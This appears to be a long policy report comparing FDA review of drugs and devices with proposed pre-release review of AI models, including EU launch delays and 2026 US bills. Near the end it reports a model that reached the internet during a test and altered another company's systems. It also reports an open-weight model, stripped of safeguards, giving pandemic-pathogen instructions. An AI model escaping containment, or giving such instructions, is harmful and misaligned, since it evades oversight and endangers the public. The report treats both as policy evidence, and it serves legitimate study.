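Review before sale has affected which companies launch a new kind of device first, where they launch it and whether they bring it to the United States at all. Between 1977 and 2007, the first high-risk device of its kind spent about seven months longer under American review than the second. From 2004 to 2013, four in five of the heart stents on sale in Europe never reached American patients. The extra American testing still seems to have been worthwhile. Prices also explain part of the order in which countries get new drugs.

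### How American approval works

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company usually runs three stages of trials, growing from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands, and then submits the results. A new kind of high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, needs "premarket approval", which also requires clinical evidence, although the trials can take many forms. Most moderate-risk devices can use a less demanding route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. On each route the company must wait for the FDA's decision, much as a Chinese chatbot provider must wait for its regulator's.

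### Why the first device waits longest

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the next company's device. In an earlier version, part of her Harvard thesis *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), she compared 847 high-risk devices in 249 categories with 693 drugs, using the dates of application and FDA approval. The later devices also needed premarket approval, so they did not save time by taking the lighter route.

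Drugs showed the opposite pattern. The first drug for a disease won approval in 19.3 months on average, compared with 23.5 months for all drugs. The FDA has good reason to hurry when patients have no other treatment, and it knows what a drug application should contain. Devices vary so much that the FDA often has to work out how to judge a new one while the company waits.

To find out what caused the delay, Stern looked at heart devices that used familiar technology but were placed in a new administrative category, such as a defibrillator with two electrodes where earlier ones had one. The first device in a new category still waited five to seven months longer. After accounting for this delay, she found that new technology itself had no measurable effect. But she had only eight groups of related devices, and her estimate is so imprecise that she could have missed an effect of several months.

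The FDA sometimes publishes guidance on what it wants to see in applications for a particular device. After it did so for nine categories of heart device, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. For drug-coated stents, the average fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. But only 15 of the devices came after the guidance, and the data include only approved devices. Any slow applications still waiting would be missing, which would make the improvement look too large.

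Stern estimates that a 7.2-month delay costs a device maker about 8% of the product's lifetime revenue. She bases this on the accounts of Medtronic, a large device maker that earned 38% of its revenue from products less than three years old. Since 7.2 months is a fifth of three years, she takes a fifth of 38%. The estimate is rough because it treats all the delayed sales as lost and assumes that a single device's revenue is spread over its lifetime in the same way that Medtronic's revenue is split between new and old products.

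The delay may also discourage companies from going first. Among makers of heart devices, the share short of money was 25% to 52% lower for those that went first than for those that followed. Review may not explain the whole difference, because small companies may have been less able to pay for original research.

A pioneer's delay may also partly explain why OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for longer than GPT-6 Astra. Officials and the company may have known better what to do the second time, but two launches are too few to tell.

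### Which countries get a product first

A company may launch a drug late in a country for reasons unrelated to safety review. *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2003) followed 85 new drugs that companies launched in Britain or the United States between 1994 and 1998. Companies made 1,167 of the 2,125 possible launches across the study's 25 countries, or about 55%. The United States had the most, with 73.

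For each drug and country, Danzon and colleagues estimated the likely price and sales from those of older drugs of the same or a related type. Companies launched sooner where they expected higher prices and sales, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income. They also launched sooner in their home countries.

A low price in one country can reduce what a company earns elsewhere, because wholesalers may buy the drug at that price and resell it where it costs more, and other governments may use the price as a benchmark for their own. The company can therefore earn more by launching late, or not at all, than by accepting the price. Within the EU, this effect on launches was strongest in the countries from which wholesalers were most likely to export. Since 1995, a single European approval has been able to cover the whole EU, so safety review can't explain why one country gets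 a drug before another when both share an approval.

Stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, are better evidence of the effect of review. Between 2004 and 2013, manufacturers needed much less evidence to sell a stent in Europe than in America. The FDA required proof that a stent was both safe and effective, while private organisations in Europe certified mainly its safety. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) tracked monthly stent prices and use at many hospitals over this period.

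Stents sold in both Europe and the United States reached European doctors 10 months earlier on average, and 17 months earlier if they were coated with a drug. At any one time, doctors could choose from 39 stents in Europe but only 11 in the United States. Penn LDI's *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* counts 109 stents in Europe and 21 in the United States over the whole study period. The 81% of European stents that never reached the United States made up only 23% of those that European doctors used, so American patients mostly missed the less popular ones.

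Many of the manufacturers were American, and the drug study suggests that companies prefer to launch at home, so the stricter American review is the most likely reason they launched in Europe first. It probably doesn't explain every stent that wasn't launched in the United States, because a company also needs a sales network there, and a minor product might not earn enough to pay for one.

### What more testing gained and cost patients

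American trials of stents were much larger than European ones. Published trials averaged 1,313 patients for stents with FDA approval and 280 for those sold only in Europe, and recruiting the extra patients took about nine months. To see whether doctors valued the results, Grennan and Town compared European use of stents that were in American trials with use of those that weren't. Doctors were about equally uncertain about both groups at first. As the trials went on, use of the stents being tested rose and became steadier, but use of the others did neither.

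Grennan and Town then built a model of how testing reduces doctors' uncertainty about a stent's quality:

1/σ² = 1/q² + 1/e² + T/a²

Here σ is the uncertainty that remains, q is how much new stents vary in quality, e is the error in the European tests, a is the error in one month of additional trials, and T is the number of months those trials last. Each month of trials adds the same amount to the right-hand side but lowers σ by less than the month before. The table holds prices and the choice of stents fixed, and the last column shows how far the average stent fell short of what its doctor expected.

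| Testing before sale | Remaining uncertainty (σ) | Patients given a stent | Shortfall per procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| Europe plus 6 months | 0.16 | 26.4% | $429 |
| Europe plus 18 months | 0.13 | 29.0% | $292 |
| Europe plus 30 months | 0.11 | 30.3% | $221 |

Longer trials also make patients wait, and because each month costs $1.6 million, some companies may decide not to launch. The researchers could not observe how many would make that decision, so they tried two assumptions. With 12 months of extra trials, 76 new stents would reach patients over ten years if the expense stopped no companies, and 32 would if it stopped every company that did not expect to earn the money back.

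The best trial length for patients was nearly the same in both cases, at 16 or 17 months beyond the European requirements. Trials of that length would have raised the benefit to European patients by 5% to 7%. American practice was close to this optimum, which counts against treating the missing stents as proof that the FDA was too strict.

Europe also learned from trials that the United States required but its own rules did not. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, the total benefit from stents in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%. The gain from stricter European rules is less than half as large after accounting for what Europe already learned from America. The EU has since tightened its device rules anyway, and Grennan and Town wrote on a London School of Economics blog that the change looked like a step in the right direction.

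The paper warns against applying its numbers to other products. If new stents had varied half as much in quality, there would have been little reason to require more testing than Europe did. The result also depends on how much doctors learn after a product goes on sale. In Europe, they learned almost nothing from ordinary use because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. If ordinary use had taught them as much as trials, at no extra cost, additional trials before sale would have been unnecessary and the total benefit would have been up to 18% higher.

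By that reasoning, a short review followed by close monitoring could work for a closed AI model, at least for harms that show up in the developer's records before they become serious. It would not work for a model with published weights, because the developer can't monitor how people use it.

Other research on devices is more favourable to light review. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not others. Where the rules were relaxed, companies produced more and better new technology, especially small ones and those with little experience of regulation. More companies entered the market, procedure prices fell, and serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly.

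The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates in *Regulating the Innovators*, a brief on the same research, that doing this across 2,500 types of device could bring gains of up to $55 billion a year. That estimate assumes the remaining types would respond as the first ones did. The FDA presumably relaxed its rules where it expected the least danger, so the rest may be riskier. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a trial is more valuable when doctors know little about a product, and Rogers's devices were familiar ones.

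### Do deadlines make reviewers careless?

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a drug. That year, Congress let the agency charge companies fees in exchange for faster decisions. The FDA now aims to decide within six months on drugs that offer an important advance and within ten months on most others. These deadlines keep companies from waiting indefinitely, but officials may rush to approve a drug in order to meet them.

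*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Records of meetings with outside advisers suggested that officials facing a deadline had less time to settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks. A drug might therefore deserve approval but reach doctors with poor instructions.

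The dispute over this claim began with a smaller study, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved near a deadline had a 14% chance of a serious safety problem, compared with 3% for others. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

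That July Carpenter admitted missing four or five severe warnings and said the FDA's own records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to the deadline and 5% of the 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few changes can alter the result a lot. The study also counted only 28% of the drugs as close to the deadline, which seems to conflict with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined "close" differently.

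FDA economist Clark Nardinelli later challenged the 2012 study as well, in *Time Enough for Safety*, written with Schick and Lanthier. They report that once they corrected errors in the data and allowed for other differences between the drugs, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The FDA had an interest in this answer, but the objection is reasonable. Reviewers probably take longest over doubtful drugs, which would then cluster near the deadline and cause more safety problems later, even if nobody rushed.

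Comparing drugs approved before and after the 1992 law avoids the argument about which approvals came close to a deadline. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 26.7 new severe warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs after the law and 21.2 before it. But the drugs and the FDA's ability to notice problems also changed over those years. Overall, I think the evidence gives some reason to worry about deadlines but does not show that they caused dangerous approvals.

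Fees and targets do not reliably make reviews faster. Sun and Ferguson studied a similar law for medical devices for the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets. They found that review times were already falling each year before the law and fell more slowly after it.

The FDA is now testing much shorter reviews. Under its pilot programme of "national priority vouchers", the agency promises decisions on selected drugs within one to two months, a period that the consumer group Public Citizen calls dangerously short. The group also objects that political appointees help choose the drugs. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), another consumer group, complains that the selection criteria include national priorities outside the FDA's remit. These are objections in principle, because the pilot is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on safety.

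The 30-day window for AI models in the United States affects officials differently. It can't rush them into approving a model, because they don't approve models, but they may have to stop testing before they have finished.

### Access before full approval

Medicine has two ways to give people a product before the usual evidence is complete, and neither is quite like an AI preview. One, expanded access (often called compassionate use), lets a patient with a serious illness and no good alternative take an unapproved drug outside a trial. The FDA agrees to nearly all requests, but the company must also agree, and it has little financial reason to because it can generally charge no more than its costs.

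Patients get early access to an unapproved drug because they badly need it, whereas OpenAI's first GPT-5.6 customers got the model because the company and officials trusted them with it. An AI developer also has its own reasons to run a preview, while a drug company gains little from expanded access.

One patient argues in *Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, that companies should be free to sell treatments for fatal diseases after the first safety studies. He was hoping to live long enough to meet his unborn child. His argument is strongest when the patient bears nearly all the risk. It is often weaker for powerful AI models, because their users may harm other people.

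Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, makes it likely that the drug will help. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials, but any doctor can prescribe the drug in the meantime. Accelerated approval is therefore closer to general availability with some tests unfinished than to a limited preview.

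In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Ramachandran (2022) told Congress that the FDA had relied on an unproven sign of benefit and approved the drug despite safety concerns among its own advisers. Biogen, the drug's maker, abandoned aducanumab in 2024 and stopped the trial meant to confirm its benefit. A company that can already sell its product has less reason to finish such a trial quickly. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that confirmatory trials be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

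### Tests that laboratories run themselves

Some medical tests reach patients without FDA review. A company that sells a test kit to hospitals needs the FDA's permission, but a laboratory that designs a test and runs it only on its own premises usually does not. For decades the FDA said it could regulate these laboratory-developed tests as devices, but it mostly chose not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase in regulation over four years. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025, holding that such a test is a professional service, not a device.

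The exemption depends on how a company supplies the test rather than on how much harm a wrong result could do. A laboratory avoids review by keeping its test in-house and selling only the results. Review under the American AI framework also depends on how a company supplies its product, but there a developer avoids review by giving its model away.

The ruling doesn't show how review would have changed the launch of these tests, because the court struck down the FDA's rule about five weeks before its first requirements were due to begin in May 2025. Laboratories may have changed their plans in 2024 in anticipation of the rule, but a laboratory that postponed a test could have done so for many other reasons.

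Companies that are exempt from review sometimes ask for it anyway. Exact Sciences was exempt because it runs its Cologuard test for bowel cancer in its own laboratories, but it obtained FDA approval in 2014 through a pilot scheme that also sped up coverage by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare coverage brought a large group of paying customers, which was worth the cost of a review. An AI developer that publishes its model's weights might similarly volunteer for a government test if banks or federal agencies would not use the model without one.

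### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Patents make delay less dangerous for a drug or device company than for an AI developer, which has no patent that stops a rival from releasing a better model next month. Patents usually last 20 years from filing, so a long review uses up part of the protection, but in the United States a company can often recover some of that time. European law offers no such extension for devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of research on European device rules, describes a model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development aimed at the EU by about 13%.

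AI models also lose their lead much sooner than medical products do. The first device in each of Stern's categories was the only one on the market for 3.8 years on average, or 2.8 years for heart devices, so a 7.2-month delay equaled 16% to 21% of that time. The median lead for an AI model on Epoch AI's index is seven weeks, so a 30-day wait equals about 60% of that lead.

Regulators also have a much better way to test drugs than to test frontier models. In a controlled trial, researchers give the drug to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the rest. This works because the main question is what the drug does to the people who take it. With a frontier model, officials worry most about a few people who would use it to attack others, and researchers can't run a trial that gives the model to a random half of them. A limited preview doesn't solve this problem, because its vetted customers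 are the people least likely to misuse the model.

Finally, drugs differ from AI models whose weights can be downloaded. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the company can stop making it, pharmacies can return their stock, and doctors can stop prescribing it. Even a late warning prevents some harm, because most patients and doctors want to avoid the danger. But someone may have downloaded a model because of its dangerous ability, so a warning may not stop them from using it.

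## Do AI companies launch later, or not at all, where rules are stricter?

Europeans often get AI products later than Americans do, although they got new heart stents months earlier. From June 2018 to May 2026, four leading American developers delayed or withheld about one in nine of their model releases in the EU, mostly because of data protection law. Very few of the known delays involved officials testing a model before its release. In the summer of 2026, the US government also began to cut off customers abroad.

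### The best-known delays

The table shows the number of days between a product's American launch and its first launch in the EU. All the products in the pre-2026 cases, except the Llama models, have now reached at least part of the EU.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Days late | Rule blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 | Data protection |
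| Claude 3 Opus, web app | 4 March 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 71 | None named |
| Google's AI Overviews | 14 May 2024 | 26 March 2025, in some countries | 316 | Several |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 | AI Act, according to reports |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | 25 September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers | Withheld | Unpredictable regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 | Digital Markets Act |
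| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 | None named |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Licence excluded EU developers | Withheld | Unpredictable regulation |
| Meta's Muse agent | 8 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 90 | None named |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones | Autumn 2026 | Still absent on 2 November | Open | Digital Markets Act |

The median of the seven completed delays is 90 days, nearly twice the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. But these are the cases that made the news, so they probably overstate how long Europeans usually wait.

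The European laws behind these cases regulate how companies use personal data, treat competitors or apply AI to people. None of them required a company to get its model approved, so a company could launch when it liked and risk a fine.

China requires approval before release in practice, and Apple Intelligence was still missing from iPhones there a year after its American launch. Apple had chosen a local partner, Alibaba, but needed the regulator's approval, and trade tension with the United States may have slowed the decision. The absence of ChatGPT and Claude from China is weaker evidence that strict rules keep products out, because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves exclude users there.

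### How common are delays?

The best systematic evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It compares launch dates in the two markets with those in the United States and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. It finds that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in Britain (about 26), so its total of 68 cases seems to count the two markets separately.

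The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, and data protection law as the main regulatory barrier. In nine cases, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law when it left, so the law's wording can't be the main reason for the difference between 11% and 7%. The study attributes the difference to the EU enforcing the law more aggressively and being slower to clarify how it applies to language models. A company may therefore launch later where it doesn't know what the regulator will accept, even if the written rules are much the same.

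Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public model in either market. Regulators had clarified some of the rules by then, and the companies had larger legal departments and more to gain from selling everywhere.

The study has some limits. Public explanations often come from the companies, which have an interest in blaming regulation. A simple count treats a week's delay the same as a year's, and a count of models can miss features such as AI Overviews. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, but the study measures only this drawback of regulation, not its benefits.

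Surveys give much higher figures than GovAI's 11%. The App Association, a trade group that Apple helps fund, reports that six in ten small technology companies in the EU and Britain face delayed access to frontier models. More than a third of developers say they have removed or downgraded features to comply with rules. These figures can be consistent with GovAI's because a single delayed model can affect thousands of companies.

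In surveys by the same group, nearly 60% of small European companies said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American ones (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60%, though the companies in the two surveys may differ in other ways.

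Data protection law can also stop products from being made, which a comparison of launch dates would miss. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half after the law took effect in 2018. Many of those apps came from very small developers, so the result may not apply to companies like Google or OpenAI.

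### Data protection

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using people's personal data, and regulators can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. A chatbot's developer needs that basis both for training data, which includes text about real people, and for the personal details users type in. Images, audio and live video add faces and voices, and GovAI found that products using these media faced greater barriers than text products.

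Bard is the case closest to a pre-release review. Google opened it to users in the US and UK in March 2023 and to most of the world in May, but not to the EU (The Irish Times, 2024). Google planned to launch it there in June. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google because its European headquarters are in Dublin, then said it had not received an assessment of the risks to people's data. Google postponed the launch, added privacy controls and agreed to report back three months after Bard's release.

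Italy's regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data that spring, and ChatGPT was offline in Italy for about four weeks, so Google had a recent example of what could happen if it went ahead with launching Bard. But the Irish regulator did not examine whether Bard could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

Meta's dispute was over training data. In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked Meta to stop its plans to train on Europeans' public posts, and Meta paused the plans. A month later, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) cites Meta's decision as an example of the GDPR hindering AI products.

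Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 gave people living in the EU and companies based there no right to use the image models, though they could still use the text-only ones. All the Llama 4 models handled images, so the same clause excluded EU residents and companies from the whole family. The clause did not apply to customers of finished products, so a French customer could use an American company's product built on Llama 4, even though a French start-up could not build one.

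The dispute eased in May 2025, when the Irish regulator let Meta go ahead with the training after Meta changed its plans. Meta seems to have dropped the exclusion for its newer open models, since the Dutch company Nebius hosts Muse Spark Open.

The Claude 3 Opus delay affected only the web app. European businesses could use the model through the API from the first day. Data protection law could explain the difference, because a company that runs a consumer app is directly responsible for its users' data, while a business that uses the API takes on much of that responsibility itself. The delay was the only time in the GovAI study that the EU had to wait for the model ranked highest on Epoch AI's index, and Britain never had to wait for a top-ranked model.

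### Competition law and Siri AI

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law meant to stop the largest platforms from shutting out competitors. Among other things, it requires Apple to give other companies' products the same access to iPhone features as its own. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations.

Apple initially withheld its AI features from European iPhones in 2024 and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple was openly admitting that it wanted to avoid competition. The features arrived 154 days after their American launch, in an update that also added several European languages.

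The second dispute is still going on. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and said it would not be available on iPhones or iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says the company would have to give rival assistants direct access to users' private data and control over users' apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple warned that attackers could hijack these assistants to steal passwords and photos. It proposed letting other assistants use the same features through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, which it wanted to introduce gradually over 18 months while Siri AI was already available.

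The European Commission called this a request for an exemption. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple’s and Apple’s only", according to AP (2026). The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* says that a delay of 18 months or more could have entrenched Apple's position in AI before rivals had an equal chance.

Apple and the Commission agree that Apple wanted to launch first and give rivals equal access later, while the Commission insisted on equal access from the start. The law allowed Siri AI only on a condition that Apple would not or could not meet in time.

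Siri AI's absence also closely matches the scope of the DMA. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the law, but not the Mac's, and Apple planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on the Mac and Vision Pro headset. Watches go without it only because they need a paired iPhone with Siri AI. If Apple had run out of time to prepare a European version, Mac users would probably have had to wait too.

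However, the DMA may not explain the whole delay. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) argues that Apple was using the law as an excuse, because Siri AI was probably unfinished and many languages were missing even from the test version. It guesses that Siri AI will reach the EU in spring 2027. In October, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026) noted that Apple had softened its tone and now spoke of working constructively with the EU. Apple was also keeping HomeView, a new tablet with a speaker, out of the EU.

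Google offers Gemini on European phones without some of its extra features. In January 2026 the European Commission began working out how Google must open Android to other AI assistants, for example by letting them send an email through the user's preferred app. Bruegel (2026), a think tank in Brussels, expected a binding decision by 27 July. Google and Apple must both open their phone systems under the same law, but Google launched a reduced product while Apple held its product back, so the law alone did not determine what each company did.

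Regnier compared the Commission to a police officer who would not exempt a driver from the speed limit. In *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, Markeviciute (2026) objects that a speed limit is clear and fixed, whereas the Commission judges each company's solution as it goes along. A company that can't predict that judgment has a reason to delay its launch even if it intends to comply.

### The AI Act

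GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had held back any release, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create new barriers.

The best candidate for a launch delayed by stricter rules is ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, which can respond to a speaker's tone. Reports in 2024 linked its absence from the EU to the AI Act's ban on inferring people's emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the ban applies only at work and in education. The ban also took effect only in February 2025, just over three months after Europeans got the feature. OpenAI may have been cautious about an untested law, but the 28-day delay was short enough for an ordinary staged launch.

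Muse is the first test in the table since the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models. It is an AI agent, running on Meta's Muse Spark model, that can manage email, book appointments and shop for its user. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) reports that Canada was the first foreign country to get it, followed by Britain in November. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December.

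Meta does not appear to have attributed the 90-day wait to any rule. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) says Europeans can choose whether Meta uses their conversations to improve its models. Privacy work may therefore account for part of the wait, and translation and connections to local services could account for the rest.

### Withholding a product to put pressure on regulators

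A company can also hold back a product to make a law unpopular. According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers suspected this in 2024, when Google's AI Overviews had reached more than 100 countries but not the EU. The companies said they were only being prudent. Google has since launched the feature in much of Europe without any change to the laws it had cited.

The suspicion that companies have more than legal reasons for delaying is most plausible for those that lose little by waiting. Apple still sells iPhones in Europe without Siri AI. Meta, which still earns advertising income when it waits, had the highest share of delayed or withheld releases in the GovAI study, at 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose subscriptions by waiting. But a company with little to lose will also wait longer when its reasons are purely legal, and Meta had an unusually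 serious dispute over personal data.

In September 2024, six days before Meta released Llama 3.2 with the EU exclusion, it and other companies published an open letter warning that inconsistent regulation would cause Europe to fall behind in AI. Meta may have believed this and also seen that withholding a model supported its case. Apple's talks with the EU seem to have improved after a settlement over alternative app stores, which would suggest that Siri AI had become part of a wider negotiation.

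### When American rules delay foreign customers

GovAI notes that by mid-2026, American security policy had arguably become a greater obstacle for Europeans than European regulation was. Developers offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, Claude Mythos and the specialist model GPT Rosalind only to selected organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos only after companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia had, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

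The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic's shutdown made Americans wait just as long. Comparing launch dates in Europe and America would therefore show no delay.

An American developer might try to avoid review at home by launching abroad first. It is unclear whether any has tried this, but it would be unlikely to work. The June order makes no exception for overseas partners. The order is voluntary, so a foreign launch would not break it, but federal suppliers would still face the same pressure to cooperate.

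Export controls make the plan even less attractive because they can prohibit serving foreign customers. Moving the servers abroad would not help much. The developer would have to send the weights to a foreign data centre, which can count as an export, and its headquarters and most of its staff would still be under American jurisdiction. The developer would also have to explain to American customers why foreigners got the model first.

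A few determined users can get around national limits on an online service. Fortune (2025) reported that when Sora was unavailable in the EU, Europeans shared guides to reaching it through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. But a bank or hospital is unlikely to base its work on a service it isn't supposed to have, and the developer can close accounts it finds in the wrong country.

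### Published weights cross borders at once

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually releases it everywhere on the same day. Europeans could download Moonshot's Kimi K3 as soon as Americans could, and neither the EU nor the US government had to approve the release. American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public.

Europeans still depend on American companies for many of these downloads. CEPS points out that the main sites for sharing models and code, Hugging Face and GitHub, are based in the United States. The US government could order them to remove a model, but this would not remove the copies Europeans already had.

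Meta's exclusion of Europeans from Llama was harder to enforce than Apple's decision on Siri AI. Apple can switch off a feature on every iPhone in the EU, but Meta could only refuse permission, and a European who ignored the licence could get a copy from someone elsewhere. The refusal mattered most to companies with lawyers and customers, which could not risk building a product on a model they had no right to use.

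## How could a review be designed so that developers have less reason to avoid it?

Developers would have the least reason to avoid a review that was short, covered open and closed models alike, and let some customers use a model while officials tested it. Such a review would need far more testing capacity than the American government has now. Most of the main proposals of 2026 would let officials stop a release, which would protect the public better against a dangerous model but give developers more reason to avoid the review.

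### Who pays when a release changes

Most customers lose little to their competitors when a launch is late, because their competitors are waiting too. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues describe two exceptions in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A business can fall behind if a competitor gets early access as a trusted partner, and the June order did not define who qualifies. A business also suffers if the new model fixes a fault in the old one, because the fault remains for another month. A small company may have to take engineers off other work to build a workaround.

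Keeping the review criteria secret hurts small developers more, since most of them have not seen the criteria. A preview helps defenders and also people who never hear about it. For example, a hospital that isn't part of the preview is safer if its software supplier takes part and fixes a flaw before hackers get the model.

The people most at risk from an untested open model may never use it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and received instructions. The instructions may not have worked, but the victims of such an attack would have had no say in how the developer released the model.

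Reviewers want some of the changes that developers make to their releases. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure should always get a model first. Such a preview reduces the danger, whereas publishing weights to escape a test leaves the model as dangerous as it was. A good design would encourage previews and remove the reward for escaping the test.

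### What Washington is considering

The two leading developers published rival plans in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released to the public, but CAISI could only recommend changes. Anthropic (2026) wants developers to hire outside evaluators and thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases. In August, Sexton went further and argued that models that fail a compulsory review should not be released to the public.

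In July the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to assess the largest developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing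 role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Congress had three serious bills before it by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the June order disclaims licensing.

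| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer and an outside evaluator | Several options, including through the courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private auditors | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Third Way's memo, August | CAISI or licensed private auditors | Yes, if the model fails |
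| MONITOR Act, December | Under rules from a new Commerce regulator | No release without approval |

### Should open models face the same review?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants open and closed models to go through the same review. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. During a security test, a testing company's error allowed the model to reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, and MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to test that version less rigorously because its weights would be public.

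Officials should test an open model with its safeguards removed, since that is the version an attacker would use. This responds to the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. That reply is weaker because a developer that runs the servers may notice and cut the customer off.

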